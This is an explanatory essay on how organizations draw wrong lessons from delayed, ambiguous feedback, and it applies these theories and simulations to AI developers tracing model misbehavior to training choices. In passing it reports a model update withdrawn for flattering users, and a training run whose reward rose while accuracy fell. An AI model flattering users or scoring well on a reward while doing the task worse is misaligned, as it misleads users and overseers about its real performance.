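# Feedback delay, causal ambiguity and superstitious learning from failure

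## What it takes to learn from a failure

Learning from failure means working out what caused a bad result and acting differently because of it. This goes wrong when the result comes late, is noisy, or could have several causes. People usually draw a lesson anyway, and it may have nothing to do with what happened. Psychologists studied this habit first, and *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on how organizations learn, applied the idea to firms and public agencies, calling it superstitious learning. Companies that train AI models now face a version of the same problem when they have to work out which of many earlier choices made a model misbehave.

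An invented example illustrates most of the difficulty. The support team of an online shop receives 120 complaints in one week. That same week, it adopts a friendlier template for replies on Monday, redesigns the contact page on Wednesday, and switches to a new courier on Friday. The next week, it receives 90 complaints. Because the team wrote the template itself and is proud of it, it credits the template for the drop and introduces friendlier wording across the whole site.

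The team has gone once around a learning cycle, the loop from belief to action to result and back to revised belief. *Strategy Making Under Causal Ambiguity*, a paper on how firms choose strategies, models decision-makers as people who hold tentative rules about which actions lead to which outcomes and who revise those rules by Bayes' rule as results come in. Applied to the shop, the rule gives an awkward answer:

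$$\frac{P(\text{template}\mid\text{drop})}{P(\text{page}\mid\text{drop})}=\frac{P(\text{drop}\mid\text{template})}{P(\text{drop}\mid\text{page})}\times\frac{P(\text{template})}{P(\text{page})}$$

The template explanation and the contact page explanation predict a drop to 90 about equally well, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. A team that favored the template three to one before the drop should still favor it about three to one afterwards, even though it feels it has more evidence.

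This is causal ambiguity, which means not knowing which of several actions or events produced an outcome. The team skipped credit assignment, the task of working out which of many earlier actions deserves the credit or blame for a result. Three changes that are each either on or off allow eight combinations, and the team has seen only two of them (all off and all on). There may also be a confounder, something that changed along with the action and may itself explain the result. For example, if a sale ended on the Sunday in between, orders would fall, and complaints would fall with them whatever the template did. The team would need to know the counterfactual, the number of complaints it would have received in the second week without the template, which nobody observed. Levitt and March mention a partial substitute, writing hypothetical histories of events that could have happened, but warn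 that these histories introduce errors of their own.

Feedback delay, the time between an action and when its result can be observed, makes this worse. If customers typically complain ten days after a parcel leaves the warehouse, the second week's complaints mostly concern the old courier. If the new courier is careless, the evidence will arrive in the third or fourth week, when the team is already changing something else.

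Things may not have improved at all. The redesigned contact page may have hidden the complaint form, so the 90 complaints may come from customers who are just as unhappy as before. Outcome ambiguity means not knowing whether an outcome was a success or a failure. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, a study of bank mergers, separates it from causal ambiguity and argues that it comes earlier, because a manager who cannot tell whether the last merger went well does not yet know which outcome to explain.

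If the template did nothing, the team's new policy is superstitious learning, a change in behavior because of an outcome that one's earlier action did not cause. Levitt and March write that the "subjective experience of learning is compelling" in such cases, but the link between action and outcome is wrong. People can't tell from the experience itself that they have made this mistake.

If the same week had ended with 150 complaints, the team would probably have blamed the courier, which nobody on the team had a stake in. Levitt and March also report research showing that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces, and that supporters of a policy are inclined to read its failure as a sign that the organization did not pursue it vigorously enough. People can therefore hold a belief more strongly after it has led to a failure.

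### Four requirements

Before anyone can learn from a failure, four things have to be true. Somebody has to notice it. They have to recognize it as a failure. They have to be able to separate its cause from the other possible causes. And that cause must still matter when they apply the lesson. (March and the political scientist Johan Olsen had earlier described four places where the learning cycle can break.)

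Noticing a failure costs money. According to Levitt and March, organizations leave much of their experience unrecorded for that reason, and some don't compare the return they expected from an investment with the return they got. A firm that never makes this comparison can lose money on the same kind of project for years without any single event that it would call a failure.

People recognize a failure by comparing a result with a target, and people in the same organization often have different targets. The shop's finance department might welcome 90 complaints as a saving in staff time, while the product team sees 90 unsolved defects. Levitt and March add that new leaders tend to judge earlier results more harshly than their predecessors did.

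Separating causes is the hardest requirement to meet in ordinary life. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a paper on collective learning, finds that the links between actions and outcomes are often ambiguous when many things change at once. Levitt and March argue that the experiments everyday events provide are far from ideal for causal inference. They add that an organization that makes frequent small changes alters the situation before it can understand it, which leads to random drift more often than to improvement. They recommend making fewer or smaller changes, although a firm that studies one arrangement for longer learns less about the alternatives.

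This requirement is not absolute, though. Zollo distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing why it works, and a firm can have a lot of the first kind of knowledge and very little of the second. His example is the chipmaker Intel, whose managers were not sure what gave their factories such high yields, so they copied every aspect of an existing plant into the next one, down to the color of the walls and the size of the screws. Copying everything is a sensible response to causal ambiguity after a success, but it does not help much after a failure because it would copy the fault too.

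The last requirement is easy to forget because a lesson can be true and still useless. If the shop establishes in the sixth week that the new courier breaks glassware, but it stopped selling glassware in the fifth, it can't use the lesson. More generally, Levitt and March point out that competitors learn and adapt at the same time, so the same routine can produce different outcomes at different times.

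### How an AI model comes to behave as it does

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks, layers of simple calculating units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers run an algorithm that goes through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, rather than writing the model's abilities as instructions.

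The network's weights start out random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. In the long first stage, pre-training, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but is not yet much use for any particular purpose. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

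*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of openly documented models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an example of both early and delayed feedback. The largest model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Because pre-training uses most of the computing power, the team settled the key decisions beforehand with small experiments, and chose the data mixture based on the benchmark scores they predicted for full-size models. The team can watch prediction errors fall from the first day of pre-training, but nobody can see how the mixture affects an assistant's conduct with users until every later stage is over, a delay that can easily run to months.

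Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Part of it is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically of good answers to imitate. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward signal scores each one, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a program, such as a test that checks whether code runs, or from a second model. In the standard version of the second approach, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, people compare pairs or sets of answers, the developer trains the second model to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.

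Developers usually combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an update to its GPT-4o model that it withdrew for flattering users, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules of conduct and whether users like the answer. The relative weighting of these signals shapes the behavior that comes out. In its simplest form the total is a weighted sum,

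$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

where each $r$ is one signal's score and each $w$ here is its importance in the total (not a weight of the network). Adding a new signal reduces the relative influence of all the old ones, even if nobody touches them. And where the algorithm receives one number for a whole answer, it has a credit assignment problem of its own. It makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including turns of phrase that happened to be there and did no good.

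A rising reward is also weak evidence of success. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few chips, reports a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. Anyone watching only the reward would have mistaken the failure for progress. This is a single small-scale run, but it is a clear case of outcome ambiguity, and the failure was exposed only because someone had thought to measure accuracy.

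For *K2-Horizon*'s largest model, the team used reinforcement learning to train five versions, each for a different kind of work, then merged their weights into one model and fine-tuned it. All of post-training took 13.3 days of running time, not counting time spent preparing data and waiting for machines, so a developer can see some effects of a reward within days. But in production, post-training rarely ends after one pass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes preference data, safety policies and reward models that developers keep revising. By the time somebody notices an odd habit in a model, developers may have changed the procedure that created it.

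The developer adds a system prompt and a harness to the model's weights, and users interact with all three. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The harness is the software around the model that manages its context, tools and settings. Changing either can alter the model's behavior without any training, and a new system prompt can take effect at once. When an answer goes wrong, the cause may therefore be last night's edit to the prompt or a choice of training data made the previous year.

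Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which are fixed tests of its ability or behavior outside normal use. They may add an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version, and a staged rollout, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Developers also tend to release changes in bundles. OpenAI describes testing many minor training adjustments independently and then combining them into a single updated model, so its engineers are in much the same position as the support team with its template, contact page and courier.

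Finding the cause of a failure can also take a long time. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models became oddly prone to using goblins in metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and had still not traced it to a reward signal when it began training a later model, GPT-5.5.

### What "opaque" means

People often call neural networks opaque, and the word invites a misunderstanding. Nothing conceals the weights from whoever holds the file. The *K2-Horizon* team published all of theirs, 758 gigabytes for the largest model, and anyone can open the file and read any number in it. What a reader cannot get from those numbers is which training example or which reward produced a given behavior. The arithmetic of training explains a good part of this. Each weight ends up at

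$$w_{\text{final}} = w_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T$$

where $w_0$ is its random starting value and each $\Delta$ is the adjustment from one training step. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, pre-training alone took 450,000 steps, and each step pooled the effect of about 34 million tokens. The file holds only the total, from which nobody can recover the individual adjustments. Each adjustment also depended on where the earlier ones had left the network, so an example might have had a different effect a month sooner. Behavior, moreover, comes from a great many weights acting together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sums up the state of knowledge by calling the inner workings of models "poorly understood".

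Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity, and it makes learning from a failure harder for outsiders. Companies seldom publish the data and decisions behind a model, even when they publish the weights. The *K2-Horizon* team also released its training data, its logs and 380 checkpoints saved during training. With records like these, a researcher can try an ablation, which means removing one component and measuring what changes. But even a complete record does not ensure that a comparison isolates the effect of one change. When the same team tested how far each training step should move the weights in models with different numbers of internal sub-networks, the amount of text per step and the length of the runs also varied. The team acknowledges that it did not hold the other conditions constant.

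An AI developer with a misbehaving model thus has better records than the support team kept, and can rerun parts of what happened if it pays for the computing time. It also has far more candidate causes to consider, some of them many months old. Can AI developers trace a failure to its cause clearly enough to learn from it, when neural networks are opaque and training choices are far removed from the behavior users meet?

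## Theories of how organizations draw the wrong lesson

Much of the theory on this subject comes from James March, an organization theorist at Stanford, and various co-authors. In *The Uncertainty of the Past* (1975), March and Johan Olsen split the learning cycle into four links: people's beliefs guide what they do at work, their individual actions combine into an action by the organization, the environment responds, and people revise their beliefs. Any of these links can break, so March and Olsen thought it unrealistic to assume, as earlier models had, that an organization would improve by repeating the cycle.

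### Where the cycle breaks

A later review of the field, Schulz (2001), describes the four breaks. In role-constrained learning, people learn something but their job doesn't let them act on it. For example, a clerk in a housing office might know, after two hundred applications, that one question on the form leads people to enter the wrong date. But another department owns the form and the rules require the clerk to use it, so the errors continue. The Systems Thinker's *Managing Organizational Learning Cycles* makes a similar point about standard operating procedures, which store past learning but can lock an organization into old habits.

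In audience learning, people act on what they have learned, but the organization doesn't follow. In Schulz's example, a staff unit develops a powerful new solution that nobody implements because of cultural inertia. Similarly, a hospital's planning team might design a shift schedule that shortens waiting times and is well received, yet every ward might still use the old one a year later.

In superstitious learning, an organization is wrong about how its action affected its environment, whereas the clerk and the planning team are both right about the facts. For example, a regional tourist board runs an advertising campaign in the same spring that the national currency loses a fifth of its value. Foreign visitors arrive in large numbers, and the board credits the campaign and doubles the advertising budget.

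The last break, learning under ambiguity, occurs when people can't tell what happened or why. According to Schulz, they then fall back on myths, illusions or ideology. Christiansen and Mouritsen (2021), in *Learning from the ambiguous past with project reviews*, object that research on reviews of finished projects tends to treat a project's past as more or less settled and agreed. But when a software project finishes four months late, the engineers may remember a client who kept changing the specification, while the sales staff may remember an engineering estimate that was never realistic. Reviewers then have to settle what happened before they can consider what to do differently.

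Superstitious learning and learning under ambiguity overlap a good deal. If the tourist board could see clearly why visitors came, it would not credit the campaign. But the two problems are different, because the board could correct its mistake by checking visitor numbers in regions that did not advertise, whereas the software firm has no second copy of its project for comparison.

### Success and failure that don't depend on the action

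Argyris and Schön trace superstitious lessons to mistaking sequence for cause. Levitt and March add a less obvious version, in which the organization would have judged the result the same way whatever it had done. In very good times almost any routine succeeds, so a firm that starts out in a boom becomes attached to whatever it tried first. In very bad times no routine succeeds, so a firm keeps replacing its routines without finding one that works.

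Moving targets can produce the same effect without a boom or a slump. Levitt and March note that researchers usually model an organization's target as some kind of moving average of its past results. A simple version is

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + a\,(X_t - T_t)$$

where $T_t$ is the target in month $t$, $X_t$ is the result, and $a$, a number between 0 and 1, is how quickly the target adjusts. Suppose a sales team's results vary at random around a stable average. If $a$ is 1, the target is always last month's result, and the team beats it about half the time by pure chance. This is as true of a team with an excellent routine as of a team with a terrible one, so "success" carries no information about the routine.

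A target that adjusts too slowly can make the best available routine look like a failure. Suppose the market shrinks and the best result the team can achieve falls from 100 to 90. If $a$ is 0.05, the target is still above 95 a year later, and the team has missed it for most of that year even with the best routine. When firms set their target at the industry average, some will stay above it for years and others below it. Levitt and March point out that the measures themselves also change, for example when accountants redefine an item.

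According to *The Plural of Goal*, a paper on learning in March's tradition, success becomes a matter of interpretation when results conflict across several goals, as they might for the online shop's finance and product teams. Levitt and March report that individual decision-makers often reinterpret their objectives or the result so that they appear successful, even when the shortfall is large. Organizations are less likely to judge results so favorably, because they usually contain people who opposed the decision and have no reason to call it a success.

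A wrong lesson can be hard to dislodge once an organization has adopted it. Levitt and March argue that routines pass on the lessons of the past but not the history behind them. For example, a new employee at the tourist board learns that the board advertises every spring but isn't told about the currency.

### Three kinds of shortsightedness

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, examine how organizations make confusing experience easier to learn from, and the drawbacks of doing so. One common method is to divide the organization into parts that affect each other as little as possible. The marketing department tries out marketing strategies, the production department tries out production methods, and each ignores its effect on the other.

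When the parts of an organization are loosely connected, problems are easier to miss but their causes are easier to find. A factory that keeps a stock of half-finished parts between two stages of production can run for days before anyone notices that the first stage is turning out bad ones. Without the stock, the whole line stops and everyone notices at once, but many people then react and adjust at the same time, which makes the fault harder to trace. Levinthal and March conclude that tightly connected systems detect errors relatively well but diagnose them relatively poorly. The right balance between tight and loose connection depends on how frequent errors are and how hard they are to diagnose.

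They also describe three things that organizations tend to overlook. The first is the distant future. Ford became so good at making the Model T cheaply that switching to the Model A meant shutting down the plant for a considerable time. Levitt and March call a related problem a competency trap, in which a firm gets decent results from an inferior method, practices it more, and never gains enough experience with a better one to make it worthwhile. The second is distant places, meaning effects beyond an organization's immediate surroundings. Copying other firms' successful experiments is often the cheapest option for a single firm, but if every firm does this, there is nothing new to copy. Similarly, within one organization, staff who patiently fix each customer's complaint relieve their managers of the pressure to fix the product.

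Finally, organizations overlook failures. As people get better at their work they fail less often, and they become confident in areas where they have little experience. Levinthal and March give the example of nuclear safety, where disasters are so rare that the people responsible for preventing them almost never experience one, and so probably overestimate their ability to prevent them. A clean record is weak evidence of safety. If a plant has a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year, the chance of ten years without one is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 percent. If the annual chance is ten times smaller, the figure is about 99 percent, so a decade without a disaster is only about 1.1 times as likely at the safer plant.

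Organizations also promote people who got good results, which depend partly on ability and partly on luck. The people at the top have therefore, on average, been luckier than they should expect to be in future. Levinthal and March conclude that organizations "systematically under-sample failure".

### Learning from one event, or from none

If disasters are too rare to learn from in the ordinary way, an organization has to learn more from each one. March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz address this problem in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991). They distinguish between a reliable interpretation, which people in the organization share, and a valid one, which is correct. An interpretation can easily be reliable without being valid, for instance when everyone in a company agrees on the wrong cause.

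One way for an organization to learn more from a short history is to study a single event in more detail, recording more aspects of it and collecting interpretations from people who see it differently. This guards against settling on the first plausible story, but it doesn't add a second event. An inquiry that lists forty contributing factors in one train crash still has only that crash from which to judge them.

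An organization can also study near-histories, events that almost happened. Near-collisions between aircraft, for example, provide many more cases than collisions do, but they are harder to interpret. When two aircraft pass too close and the pilots react in time, the event is evidence that the system is dangerous, because the aircraft came so close, and also that it is safe, because the pilots prevented a collision. An airline can therefore use the same event to support whichever conclusion it prefers.

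The third option is to construct hypothetical histories of events that could have happened. Levitt and March see a political advantage in this, because arguments about responsibility and legal liability make it harder to work out the cause of a real accident, whereas nobody is liable for a hypothetical one. But imagined accidents depend on what the people who construct them already believe about causes. If a chemical company wrongly thinks that its valves are the weak point, it can simulate a thousand leaks and attribute every one to a valve.

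Levitt and March advise making fewer or smaller changes, but they also recommend large changes over small ones to cope with complicated causes. A small change leaves the situation recognizable, while the effect of a large one stands out from the noise. A manager can't follow both recommendations at once, but under either one it still makes sense to avoid making several changes at the same time.

### The hot stove effect

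Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe a mistake that, unlike the problems above, doesn't require anyone to misread their experience. They call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose a firm has a routine that earns 5 every month. It hears of a new routine, which earns 10 in seven months out of ten and nothing in the other three, at random. The new routine earns 7 on average, so the firm ought to switch. It doesn't know this, but it expects about 6 and decides to try. After each month it moves its estimate halfway toward the latest result:

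$$\text{new estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{old estimate}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{result})$$

In the first month the new routine earns nothing. The firm's estimate falls from 6 to 3, which is less than 5, so the firm goes back to the old routine. The estimate is now wrong by 4 and will stay wrong, because the firm will never see another result from the new routine.

A lucky start only postpones this. If the first month brings 10, the estimate rises to 8, but a month with no earnings would then cut it to 4. Because the estimate never reaches 10, halving it always takes it below 5, so the firm quits at the first bad month. The chance of getting through ten months without one is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 percent, so roughly 97 out of a hundred such firms would abandon the better routine within ten months.

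The opposite mistake, overestimating a new routine, doesn't last. Suppose the new routine is worse than the old one, earning 10 in only three months out of ten, but starts with a good month. The firm overestimates it and keeps using it, and the next bad month corrects the estimate. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, states the general rule that people who pursue what looks good and avoid what looks bad will correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. He extends this to cases where people use a disappointing option less often without dropping it entirely.

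The hundred firms in the example have no built-in dislike of risk or change, though an outsider watching them would probably call them timid. They illustrate Denrell and March's main claim, that behavior usually attributed to traits such as risk aversion can come from the way people learn.

*Hot Stove Effect*, a short summary of research on the idea, notes that other people often push us back toward things we would have avoided, as when a boss orders an employee to try something again. An organization could deliberately counter this avoidance by giving rejected ideas a second trial. A second trial may take more resources, however, if the organization loses what it knew about an idea when it rejects it. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who gains more precise information with each opportunity accepted, and whose accumulated information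 falls back to a baseline after each rejection.

### How quickly to learn from noisy results

The firms in the example could also have taken the simpler option of reacting less to each result. If they moved their estimate only a tenth of the way toward each result, one bad month at the start would lower it from 6 to 5.4, and they would carry on. They would quit within the first two months only if both were bad, which happens 9 percent of the time. The faster learners have a 51 percent chance of quitting in the same period.

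*Cautious Exploitation*, a recent paper in *Organization Science*, examines this choice in a much larger computer model. The organization faces a great many options, like a gambler choosing among slot machines that pay out at different rates, where even a good machine often pays nothing. The paper distinguishes the difficulty of finding a good option from the difficulty of evaluating one. Edison faced the first when he was looking for a light bulb filament. He had a huge number of materials to try, but he could see immediately whether one gave enough light. Product development involves the second, because even a sound method will produce some flops, so a flop doesn't show that the method is bad.

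When evaluation is hard, the organization in the model does best if it changes its beliefs slowly and nearly always picks the option it believes is best. Slow learning pools the results of many trials, so the organization thinks less of an option after one disappointment but switches to another only after a run of them. Trying other options at random works less well because it disrupts the use of good options as readily as bad ones.

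Slow learners take longer to abandon a routine that has stopped working. For example, a firm might expect 9 a month from a routine that suddenly stops earning anything, and quit once its estimate falls below 5. It would quit after one month if it moved its estimate halfway toward each new result, but after six if it moved a tenth of the way. Consistent with this, *Cautious Exploitation* finds that a slightly faster learning rate works better when the payoffs of the options shift over time. When the only difficulty is finding a good option, as with the filament, deliberate exploration becomes important again. Schulz reports a related result from a model that Levinthal and March published in 1981, in which fast learners adapted as quickly to false signals as to correct ones.

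*Cautious Exploitation* cites experiments in which people give more weight to recent events than to earlier ones, even when the problem hasn't changed. This suggests that people react to new results faster than is good for them, though it doesn't show how much faster, and an organization may react more slowly than its members.

### What theory can and cannot show

A model of this kind can show that a mechanism is possible. In the hot stove example, a firm can permanently reject a good option without bias, office politics or carelessness. Such a rejection is therefore not enough evidence to conclude that the firm is risk-averse.

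An example like this can't show how common the mechanism is, because its outcome depends on numbers the theorist chose. If the new routine earned 6 in half the months and 8 in the other half, its average would still be 7, and none of the hundred firms would ever drop it. Observation is needed to tell whether real business decisions look more like the first version or the second. The examples also assume that each result arrives before the next decision, which simulations of delayed feedback do not assume.

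Some observations fit the theory. *Hot Stove Effect* cites a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin, who found that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. The hot stove effect would predict this, but the same behavior would be expected if bankruptcy simply frightened people. Researchers can rarely count how often firms mistakenly reject good options, because firms rarely know what those options would have earned. Field studies such as Zollo's of bank mergers therefore have to approach the question indirectly.

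March wrote or co-wrote five of the main works described here, from the 1975 cycle to the hot stove effect. These works build on one another, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

March's own work also gives reasons for more optimism. According to *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, he showed in a 1991 model that people in an organized system can learn even when causes are very unclear, although critics have called the model narrow and stylized. Levinthal and March describe a process in which individuals adopt the organization's shared beliefs, while those beliefs improve by absorbing useful departures from them. This works better if newcomers do not conform too quickly. It also requires some way to tell which departures were useful, which may be missing after an ambiguous failure.

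There is firmer evidence that organizations do learn in some settings. Levitt and March review studies of manufacturing, starting with aircraft production in the 1930s, in which the labor cost of the $n$th unit approximately follows

$$C_n = C_1\, n^{-a}$$

When $a$ is 0.32, for instance, each doubling of total output cuts the cost per unit by about a fifth. The pattern holds reasonably well across many products and countries. But few settings favor learning as much as building the same airframe hundreds of times, and Levinthal and March caution that such studies generally don't show how the improvement happened.

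An AI developer could suffer all four of March and Olsen's breaks. In role-constrained learning, an engineer who runs evaluations may suspect that a reward signal is teaching the model to flatter users but have no authority to change it. In audience learning, a safety team might build a better filter for training data that the team training the next model never adopts. Superstitious learning would occur if the company rewrote the system prompt after a wave of complaints and made the new wording standard in every later product when the complaints died down, although they did so because the users who had been provoking the behavior lost interest. The company would be learning under ambiguity if a release combined new data, a new reward and a new harness, and users found the model worse. A perfectly transparent neural network would not help the engineer or the safety team, who already know what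 is wrong. It would help with the system prompt and the bundled release, where the difficulty is finding the cause, but the company would still need to know what its users were doing.

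## Simulations of learning when results come late

The firms in the hot stove example knew each month's result before they made the next decision. A firm that trains its staff or puts off servicing a machine waits much longer to see the effects. Several researchers have used computer simulations to study how delay affects a learner when most other difficulties, such as noise and office politics, are removed. A simulated learner is a program that picks an action, receives a payoff, and adjusts its stored estimates of what each action is worth.

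### When the payoff depends on earlier actions

Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, simulated organizations that choose among three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The payoff depends on the current action and on the previous $K$ actions. In the base case it is

$$r_t = \frac{a_t}{2}\times\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2-a_{t-i}}{2}$$

where $a_t$ is the action in period $t$. One can picture a field that needs rest. Action 0 leaves it fallow for a year, action 1 plants a light crop, and action 2 plants a full crop, which pays 1 if the field has rested for the last $K$ years and less if it hasn't.

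The best policy is $K$ periods of action 0 followed by one of action 2, which earns an average of $1/(K+1)$ per period. If $K$ is 3, the farmer earns nothing for three years and 1 in the fourth, an average of 1/4. A light crop every year would earn only 1/16, and a full crop every year would earn nothing, because each crop would follow another.

A full crop can be an excellent or a terrible choice, depending on the last few years. The learner therefore needs a separate estimate for each action after each possible history of $K$ actions. There are $3^K$ such histories, or situations, so the number grows exponentially with the delay. The table gives the count for three delays and the results of a test in which Rahmandad tuned the learner's settings for each delay.

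| $K$ | Situations | Estimates to learn | Best average payoff | Periods until performance settled | Organizations following the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 1/2 | 64 | 76% |
| 3 | 27 | 81 | 1/4 | 252 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 243 | 729 | 1/6 | 2,690 | 2.3% |

Each extra period of delay multiplied the settling time by about 2.8, close to the threefold growth in the number of situations. But with the longer delays, nearly all the organizations settled on a policy worse than the best one.

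Another reason, Rahmandad found, is that learners undervalue the intermediate steps of a long-term strategy because they haven't yet experienced its benefits. The first three fallow years yield nothing, and until the farmer has completed the whole sequence, he can't tell a fallow year that leads to a large harvest from a wasted one. A light crop, meanwhile, produces a small harvest at once if there has been no full crop recently. The farmer comes to value fallow years less, so he leaves the field fallow less often and becomes less likely to complete the sequence. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the farmer gives up on a good strategy without having completed it even once.

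In ten randomly chosen simulations of the same problem with the same settings, including $K$ at 4, one organization found the best policy and the others locked into various inferior cycles. Each had repeated whatever happened to produce reasonably good results early on. In a sample of one hundred such simulations, each 40,000 periods long, organizations tried most actions in most situations fewer than ten times.

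The problem is solvable. When Rahmandad made the organizations spend the first 60 percent of the simulation choosing evenly among the actions they had tried, 97 percent of them ended up with the best policy at $K=3$ and 89 percent at $K=5$. But this exploration took 600 periods at $K=3$ and 4,800 at $K=5$, or 50 and 400 years if a period is a month.

### Misjudging the delay

Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, gave their learners an easier task, with a single best answer that never changes. An earlier conference version of the work, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, describes it through a plant manager who divides 100 units of staff time among three activities. The payoff is

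$$\text{payoff} = I^{1/2}\,A^{1/3}\,B^{1/6}$$

where $I$ can stand for the time spent on process improvement and $A$ and $B$ for the time spent on the other two activities. The best split is 50, 33.3 and 16.7, which pays 36.4.

The researchers tried four learning rules of increasing sophistication. Under the reinforcement rule, the learner gives more weight to any allocation it credits with a good payoff. Under myopic search, it makes small random changes and keeps those that beat its recent average. The correlation rule tracks whether the payoff rises and falls with each activity and shifts time accordingly. The regression rule uses all the data so far to estimate the payoff equation. The researchers supplied the correct form of the equation, so the learner only has to estimate the numbers in it.

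With no delay, all four rules averaged between 94 and almost 100 percent of the best payoff after 240 periods. The 2009 article reports that they also found the best allocation reliably when the learner correctly estimated the delay. According to the conference version, the three simpler rules still have a difficulty, because a result that takes three months to arrive shows how the manager should have changed the allocation of three months ago, and the manager may have changed the allocation again since then.

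Learners performed badly when they misjudged the delay. In one test, Rahmandad and colleagues delayed the effect of $I$ by up to 16 periods while the learner assumed that it was immediate. As the delay grew, all four rules did worse on average than a manager who ignores experience, picking an allocation at random and never changing it, which yields 74.5 percent of the best payoff.

The payoff formula shows why. Suppose the manager switches from an equal split, which pays 33.3, to the best split. The cut to $B$ takes effect at once, but the extra improvement work won't help for months, so the payoff falls to 29.7. A manager who expects immediate results will conclude that the best split is a mistake. Switching back is even more misleading. If the manager returns to an equal split after years of using the best one, the payoff jumps from 36.4 to 40.8, because the plant still benefits from the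 earlier improvement work. It falls to 33.3 only after the delay, and by then the manager may well blame something else.

A more sophisticated learning rule gave limited protection against misjudging the delay. Across 3,000 simulations with randomly drawn delays and beliefs, the regression rule had the highest average payoff, but it relied more heavily on the assumed delay and so lost more the further that assumption was from the truth. Each period of error in the estimated delay lowered its payoff by about 2.6 percentage points of the best payoff, compared with about 0.7 for the reinforcement rule.

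Many learners also stopped searching for a better allocation because small changes to their current one brought no visible improvement, so they treated it as the best available. Rahmandad and colleagues did not let the learners revise their beliefs about the delay. One could object that a sensible manager would do so, but they reply that this would be hard because nothing in the results shows that the delay is causing the trouble. Even for capital investment, a consensus on the length of the delays took decades to emerge.

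### Two learners at once

Other people's learning can confuse a learner as much as a delay can. *Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team* (Lounamaa and March, 1987) models a team in which two members revise their beliefs about each other from experience while a coordinator also adjusts. Learning was a powerful way to improve the team's performance, but the simultaneous adjustments could confound that learning.

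In a simple example, two departments share a warehouse that should hold 10 pallets but holds 6. Each department notices the shortfall and orders 4 more, so the warehouse ends up with 14. Each then removes 4, which brings it back to 6, and the cycle can repeat forever. Each department might also wrongly conclude that ordering 4 pallets brings 8.

Lounamaa and March suggest learning more slowly, making fewer changes at once, and scaling the size of the changes. In the warehouse, either of the first two is enough. If only one department adjusts, it gets the right number immediately. If both correct a quarter of the gap each time, the gap halves with every round. The same advice would apply to an AI developer whose teams change different parts of a product in the same week.

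### Giving credit to the steps in between

In *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004) model an organization that receives no payoff until it completes a long sequence of actions. The task is equivalent to setting a panel of ten on-off switches, where only one of the 1,024 possible settings produces a payoff. The organization can flip one switch per period, and it can't see how close it is to the right setting. At first it flips switches at random and needs more than 1,000 periods on average to succeed. After each success it starts again from a new random setting, for a hundred rounds in total.

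This is credit assignment in a pure form, since most of the thousand flips before the first success did nothing to bring it about. The solution is to reward an action for leading to a situation that the organization already considers valuable, even if it pays nothing itself. After each action, the organization updates its estimate $Q$ of the value of action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[R + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

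Here $R$ is the immediate payoff, $s'$ is the situation the action led to, and $a'$ is the best action known there. The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much credit passes back to the earlier action. Denrell and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\gamma$ at 0.9.

Suppose success has a reward of 1 and every estimate starts at 0. The first success raises the value of the final flip to 0.2. The value of the flip before it stays at 0, because the situation it led to still had a value of 0 at the time. If the organization takes the same route again, that earlier flip leads to a situation with a value of 0.2, so its value rises to $0.2\times0.9\times0.2=0.036$. The value of the flip before that doesn't rise until the third success. Credit moves back one step per repetition, so on a ten-step route the value of the first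 flip stays at 0 until the tenth success.

After many repetitions, the final flip would be worth 1, the one before it 0.9, and the first flip $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. The organization can then succeed by moving toward higher values. After 100 rounds, organizations that learned this way needed about 22 periods to succeed, while those with $\gamma$ at 0, which gave credit only to the final flip, needed about 192. The shortest route from a random setting averages five flips, so even the better learners still took quite indirect routes.

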